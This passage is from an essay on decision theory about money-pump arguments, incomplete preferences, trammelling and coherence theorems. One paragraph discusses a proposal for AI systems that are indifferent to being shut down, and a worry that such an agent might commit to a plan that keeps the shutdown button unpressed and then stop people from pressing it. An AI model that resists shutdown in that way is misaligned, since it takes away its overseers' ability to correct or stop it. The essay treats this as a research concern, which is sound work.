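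Petersen's rule prevents this in two ways. An agent that has declined B won't take B-minus, so it has no reason to be cautious at offer 3. The agent also never accepts A-minus at offer 1, because that is worse than declining every offer.

Gustafsson would again call the lost option a sunk cost. That objection is weaker here than against someone who sticks to a plan for a coin toss, because at the second swap the agent cannot rank the options it still has. It has to choose somehow, and taking the lost option into account protects it from sure losses without making it give up anything it now prefers.

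Thornley adds that Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI concerns what capable artificial agents will do. That argument works only if such agents in fact obey separability, and they have an obvious reason not to. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability altogether, arguing that updateless agents do better without it. The reply to Gustafsson requires only that the past matter when present preferences leave the choice open.

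### Would the agent want to fill its gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Wentworth had once defended such agents, but Nate Soares persuaded him that they miss out on gains.

In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
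|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, which is the same pattern as A, A-minus and B. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

Now suppose a fair coin decides whether they start with mushroom and can switch to anchovy, or start with anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. Before the toss, their plans are worth:

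| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both switches | 2 | 1.5 |
| Switch only from mushroom | 3 | 1 |
| Switch only from anchovy | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Make both switches | 2.5 | 2 |

They refuse both switches if they keep their vetoes, but if each gives up one veto, they make both switches and each gains half a point. The contract amounts to a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If the two cases weren't equally likely, they could let chance decide whether a veto applies. If they started with anchovy 60% of the time, for example, David could give up his veto with probability 2/3. The overall chance of anchovy would stay at 60%, and the 40% chance of mushroom would become a 40% chance of pepperoni.

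Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable, because the system can always gain by completing them. They present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. John and David ignore future offers when they trade, but think ahead when they sign the contract. John and David also need to agree on which offers are likely, and new information could change what the contract should require.

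A more basic reply is that a single agent with these gaps can avoid the loss without deciding how anchovy compares with anything. In the table, refusing both switches is the only plan that is worse than another for both people. The agent can compare plans before the toss, reject that one and pick any of the other three. Wentworth and Lorell reach their conclusion partly because they assume that an agent refuses to trade when it can't rank the options, whereas Petersen's agent may choose either.

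Their argument does work against an agent that respects separability. Such an agent decides on each switch after the toss without regard to the other side of the coin, so it could refuse both. An agent with incomplete preferences can prevent this either by completing them or by letting its choice on one branch depend on its plan for the other.

### Acting as if the gaps had closed

Once the agent has picked a plan, it may behave just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls the loss of freedom through repeated choices *trammelling*, and argues that his rule causes no trammelling when the agent knows what it might face. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of the hay was still arbitrary.

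In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replied that this merely "frontloads all the trammelling". On his view, the agent picks one of several complete rankings at the start and follows it from then on. Petersen answered that we can't infer a preference from such a pick. An agent that today chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar may choose the egg plus a dollar if it faces the same options again.

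Wentworth wants to know what the agent will do. On a single known problem, its behaviour may well fit a complete ranking, just as Alice's and Bob's choices on any one list fit some fixed weights. Petersen, however, wants to know which plans the agent would have been willing to adopt, and a complete ranking would get that wrong.

The difference matters for one proposed use of preference gaps. Thornley has suggested designing AI systems with no preference about when someone shuts them down, so that they have no reason to spend resources controlling the shutdown button. Wentworth worried that an agent might pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that his rule alone doesn't prevent this and pointed to further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

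Unexpected offers can permanently close some gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further trades, and is then offered A-minus. An extended version of the rule makes it refuse, as if it preferred the album to A-minus. Petersen shows that this effect is limited when there are no chance events and the options fall into groups, such that the agent can rank any two options within a group but none across groups. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily between the best options in different groups. Here the two versions of the egg form one group and the album forms another, so the agent remains free to choose either A or B. If the surprise brings no new options, no gaps close.

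### The search for a theorem

Thornley showed that the cited theorems don't link expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies, but some other theorem might. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states a precise conjecture about a player who makes choices over infinitely many turns while gradually learning about a hidden state. Some outcomes may be better than others, and some pairs may be unranked. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some probabilities over the hidden states and some utilities that respect the ranking of outcomes.

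The post then gives a counterexample. The hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, or can pick a number by counting up one step per turn and then stopping. The player loses if the pick matches the hidden number and wins otherwise. Winning is better than not playing, which is better than losing.

Refusing is undominated, because any number the player picks might be the hidden one. But it never maximises expected utility. Let g be the utility gained by winning instead of refusing, and l the utility lost by losing. Picking a number with probability p of being the hidden one is better than refusing if

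(1 − p)g > pl, or p < g / (g + l)

There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some of them have a probability below this limit, however bad losing is. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player only needs a number with a probability below 1 in 1,000,001.

The counterexample depends on there being infinitely many numbers to pick, not on gaps in the player's preferences, since the player can rank all three outcomes. According to the post, the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for single-turn games, but the conjecture remains open for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter thought that a player who refuses every good bet because losing is possible must be making a mistake, even if the strategy is undominated. The author replied that we can't appeal to good odds, because the theorem was meant to establish whether the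 player should have odds at all.

Another commenter expected undominated strategies to look more like expected utility maximization as problems get more complicated, but only if the agent doesn't have too many gaps in its preferences. The commenter imagined a woman who turns down a suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and refuses them because of Thornley's rule. If she can't compare being single with any of these marriages, her strategy isn't dominated. An agent with more such gaps has fewer dominated strategies to avoid.

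### Two closed boxes

Dropping completeness leaves open whether to keep independence. Petersen's results for uncertain outcomes represent the agent by a set of utility functions, each of which averages the utilities of outcomes weighted by their chances. The agent prefers one plan to another only if every function favours it. Such an agent still satisfies independence.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that independence and *negative dominance* conflict whenever an agent has gaps over a rich enough range of options. Negative dominance is the principle that if we prefer one lottery to another, we must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Suppose one of an agent's utility functions counts an apple as worth four oranges, and the other counts an orange as worth four apples. A fair coin decides whether the agent gains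 three apples and loses an orange, or gains three oranges and loses an apple. The agent can't rank either result against keeping what it has, because its utility functions disagree about each. But on average it gains one apple and one orange, so both functions favour the gamble. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to keeping what it has without preferring either possible result, which violates negative dominance.

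A fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the left box, since it offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar. Yet the agent knows that if it looked inside, it would have no preference, because adding a dollar to either item doesn't make the agent prefer it to the other.

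Suppose the agent takes the left box, opens both and gets an offer to swap. If it would swap whichever way the coin had landed, it ends up with the contents of the right box and without the dollar. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent turned down a lottery between the egg and the album, and if its preference gaps are wide enough, it considers neither item worse than that lottery. To keep its preference for the left box, the agent must refuse to swap for at least one outcome of the coin toss.

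This constrains the agent across decisions without requiring it to rank the egg against the album. It is stronger than dynamic consistency, because an agent could plan to swap on both sides and then carry out that plan. But the agent can't apply it by looking only at the two open boxes in front of it, because whether it may swap an egg for an album depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore gives up separability too. It has less to explain than Alice and Bob do when they go to Atlanta, though, since it never has to turn down something it would otherwise prefer.
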